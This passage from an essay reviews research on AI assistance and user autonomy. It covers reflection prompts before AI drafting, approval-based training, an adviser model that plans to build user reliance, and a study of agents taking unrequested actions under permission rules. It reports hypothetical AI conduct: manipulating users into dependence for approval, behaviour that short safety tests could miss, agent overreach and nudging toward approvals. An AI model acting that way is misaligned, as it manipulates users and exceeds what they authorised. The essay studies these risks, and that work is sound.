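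| Version | Feeling in control | Satisfaction | Fit with own goals | Minutes in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 117 |
| Focus | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 145 |
| Switch | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 107 |

Switch got the best ratings even though people could turn off its limit with a tap. But its lead over Focus was statistically clear only for satisfaction. Everyone used Switch last, so familiarity may have raised its ratings. Lukoff and colleagues also made Explore worse than necessary by adding the word "viral" to every search.

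Many participants searched for and watched what they had come for before turning on recommendations. The analyst's rule similarly controls the order of work without limiting total AI use. Participants spent the most time in Focus and still rated it well above Explore, which suggests that time spent is a poor measure of whether a limit is working.

### Eleven more minutes on a brief

The interface can also prompt users to think before the AI writes. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 American workers write two briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, about half had to go through two panels before the system produced a draft. One panel had questions about the message, the reader and the aim, and the other offered ways to divide up the task.

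Workers with the panels wrote slightly better briefs, scoring 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. They still did slightly better on the second brief, when nobody had the panels, and they gave the AI clearer instructions. Some evidence suggested that they remembered their topics better three days later, but only 159 people answered the follow-up survey. All the writing involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether the panels protect a person's ability to write without it.

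The first brief took workers 28 minutes with the panels and 16 without them. Workers who had the panels also found the task more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. The lower ratings may be partly fair, given the extra time. But a developer who chose the interface that users rated as more helpful would have dropped the one that produced better work.

### An assistant that learns from approval

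Developers train AI systems partly on such judgements. In a common method, people rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the system to produce ones they would rate highly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours whatever satisfies the user in the moment. An answer that saves effort gets a good rating within seconds. Any resulting loss of skill appears months later, spread over thousands of answers, and no rating records it.

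This problem would exist even if no user were present-biased. A perfectly patient analyst will still give a good AI draft full marks if the rating question covers only the draft and not how having AI write it affects the analyst's own skill. Training on these ratings then resembles melioration, because the developer's method leaves out the later effects.

Measuring over a longer period isn't enough by itself. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to counting how long users stayed with a service, but users also stay when they can't manage without it. They acknowledge that some developers train systems on written principles as well as ratings, but say these methods still mostly judge one answer at a time. They make an argument about incentives and don't measure how much harm such training does.

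*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what an adviser might do if it planned ahead to win approval. In its example, a driver asks for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later, the driver can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the habit of overruling the advice is gone.

Write ε for the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round,

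new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. (This δ is not a discount factor.) If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance climbs towards two thirds. If the adviser then stops building it, reliance takes about 14 rounds to halve.

An adviser that seeks approval can give the best answer now or one that builds reliance and earns more approval later. Which strategy earns more in total depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message that builds reliance loses the adviser 1.45 units of approval in the first round and gains it 0.1 in every later round. The later gains total 1.4 over 15 rounds and 1.5 over 16, so the message raises total approval only if the relationship lasts at least 16 rounds. In Oberman's own example, the best strategy also changes between 15 and 16 rounds.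 A safety test with short conversations could therefore miss behavior that would appear only in a longer relationship.

Oberman shows that a cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, as long as the interaction can't change the cap. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure restores control the person has already lost. The analyst's rule is such a cap only if a persuasive assistant can't talk the analyst out of it, which is another reason to delay changes to the rule by a day.

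The model describes what an ideal approval-seeking adviser would do, but doesn't show that any existing system does it. It also leaves out people who learn from advice and use it to make their own plans. That omission matters because an analyst who studies AI drafts critically may become harder for an adviser to steer.

### Deciding for the user

Suppose a developer responded to these worries by building an assistant that refused to draft anything until the user had written 300 words. This would suit the analyst, but it would annoy someone who already writes well and wants to finish work, and it would insult someone who has thought about the skill and decided to let it decline.

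*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairments, describes systems that limited long conversations or suggested doing something else. Users did not always welcome this, particularly when the AI was easier to reach than other people. Caregiver controls could also leave users with less say over their own information.

A developer who wants to serve users' long-run wishes has to find out what they are. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's wants, goals, commitments and values can conflict, that all of these change over time, and that using a technology helps to form them. Asking about a preference can also change it. If a user who has relied on AI for two years says they no longer care about writing, they may have learned what matters to them or may be accepting a loss, and a developer can't tell which from a chat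 log. Denton and colleagues accept that their proposal raises questions of paternalism and that standards of well-being differ between cultures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that policymakers have little long-term evidence about how AI affects people's autonomy.

These objections are strong against an assistant that imposes its developer's idea of a good life, but weaker against one that helps people keep their own rules. Such an assistant could ask once, on a day with nothing due, what work, if any, the user wants to keep doing themselves. It could then remind the analyst of the first-draft rule when they ask for a draft, and delay any change to the rule until the next day. This still favours what the user planned over what they want while working, and the plan can be wrong, so the rule should expire after a few months unless the user renews it.

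### "Always allow"

AI agents send messages, buy things and delete files for people, and they often stop to ask permission. A user who tires of these requests can grant a standing permission, which decides a series of future actions at once. This is choice bundling, but it can leave the user worse off than deciding each time.

Bundling helped in the earlier examples because the choices were alike and the person could see what they added up to. Permission for an AI to "send messages" covers very different choices, from a note about lunch to an unfinished brief sent to a minister. People may also grant it in the middle of a task, when agreeing stops the interruptions immediately and any harm lies in the future. A decision made when the immediate reward is most tempting then covers every later message.

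A standing permission can still be worth the time it saves. If an agent asks for approval of ten messages each working day and each answer takes five seconds, the user spends about three and a half hours a year answering. The permission is worse than answering if it lets through even one message that does more harm than the loss of those hours, and the user would have stopped that message if asked.

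Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people set such rules. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group had an AI model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

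The rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They saw 11 prompts instead of 18, but didn't clearly save time once Yan counted the minutes they spent setting the rules.

Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the time and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so careless blanket permissions were not the main cause. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules, but they may have felt that the rules were already protecting them.

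So the experiment shows little harm from standing permissions, partly because so few people granted them. It does show that a rule does little to constrain people's choices if they still decide each case as it arises, as some of the Python students also found. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that agents might subtly nudge people towards saying yes, which may make case-by-case approval weaker still.

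The analyst could use "never" for the few actions they would always refuse, such as sending a brief outside the office, and "allow" for similar actions that are easy to undo, such as moving internal meetings. They would then see fewer prompts and be more likely to read each one before approving it.
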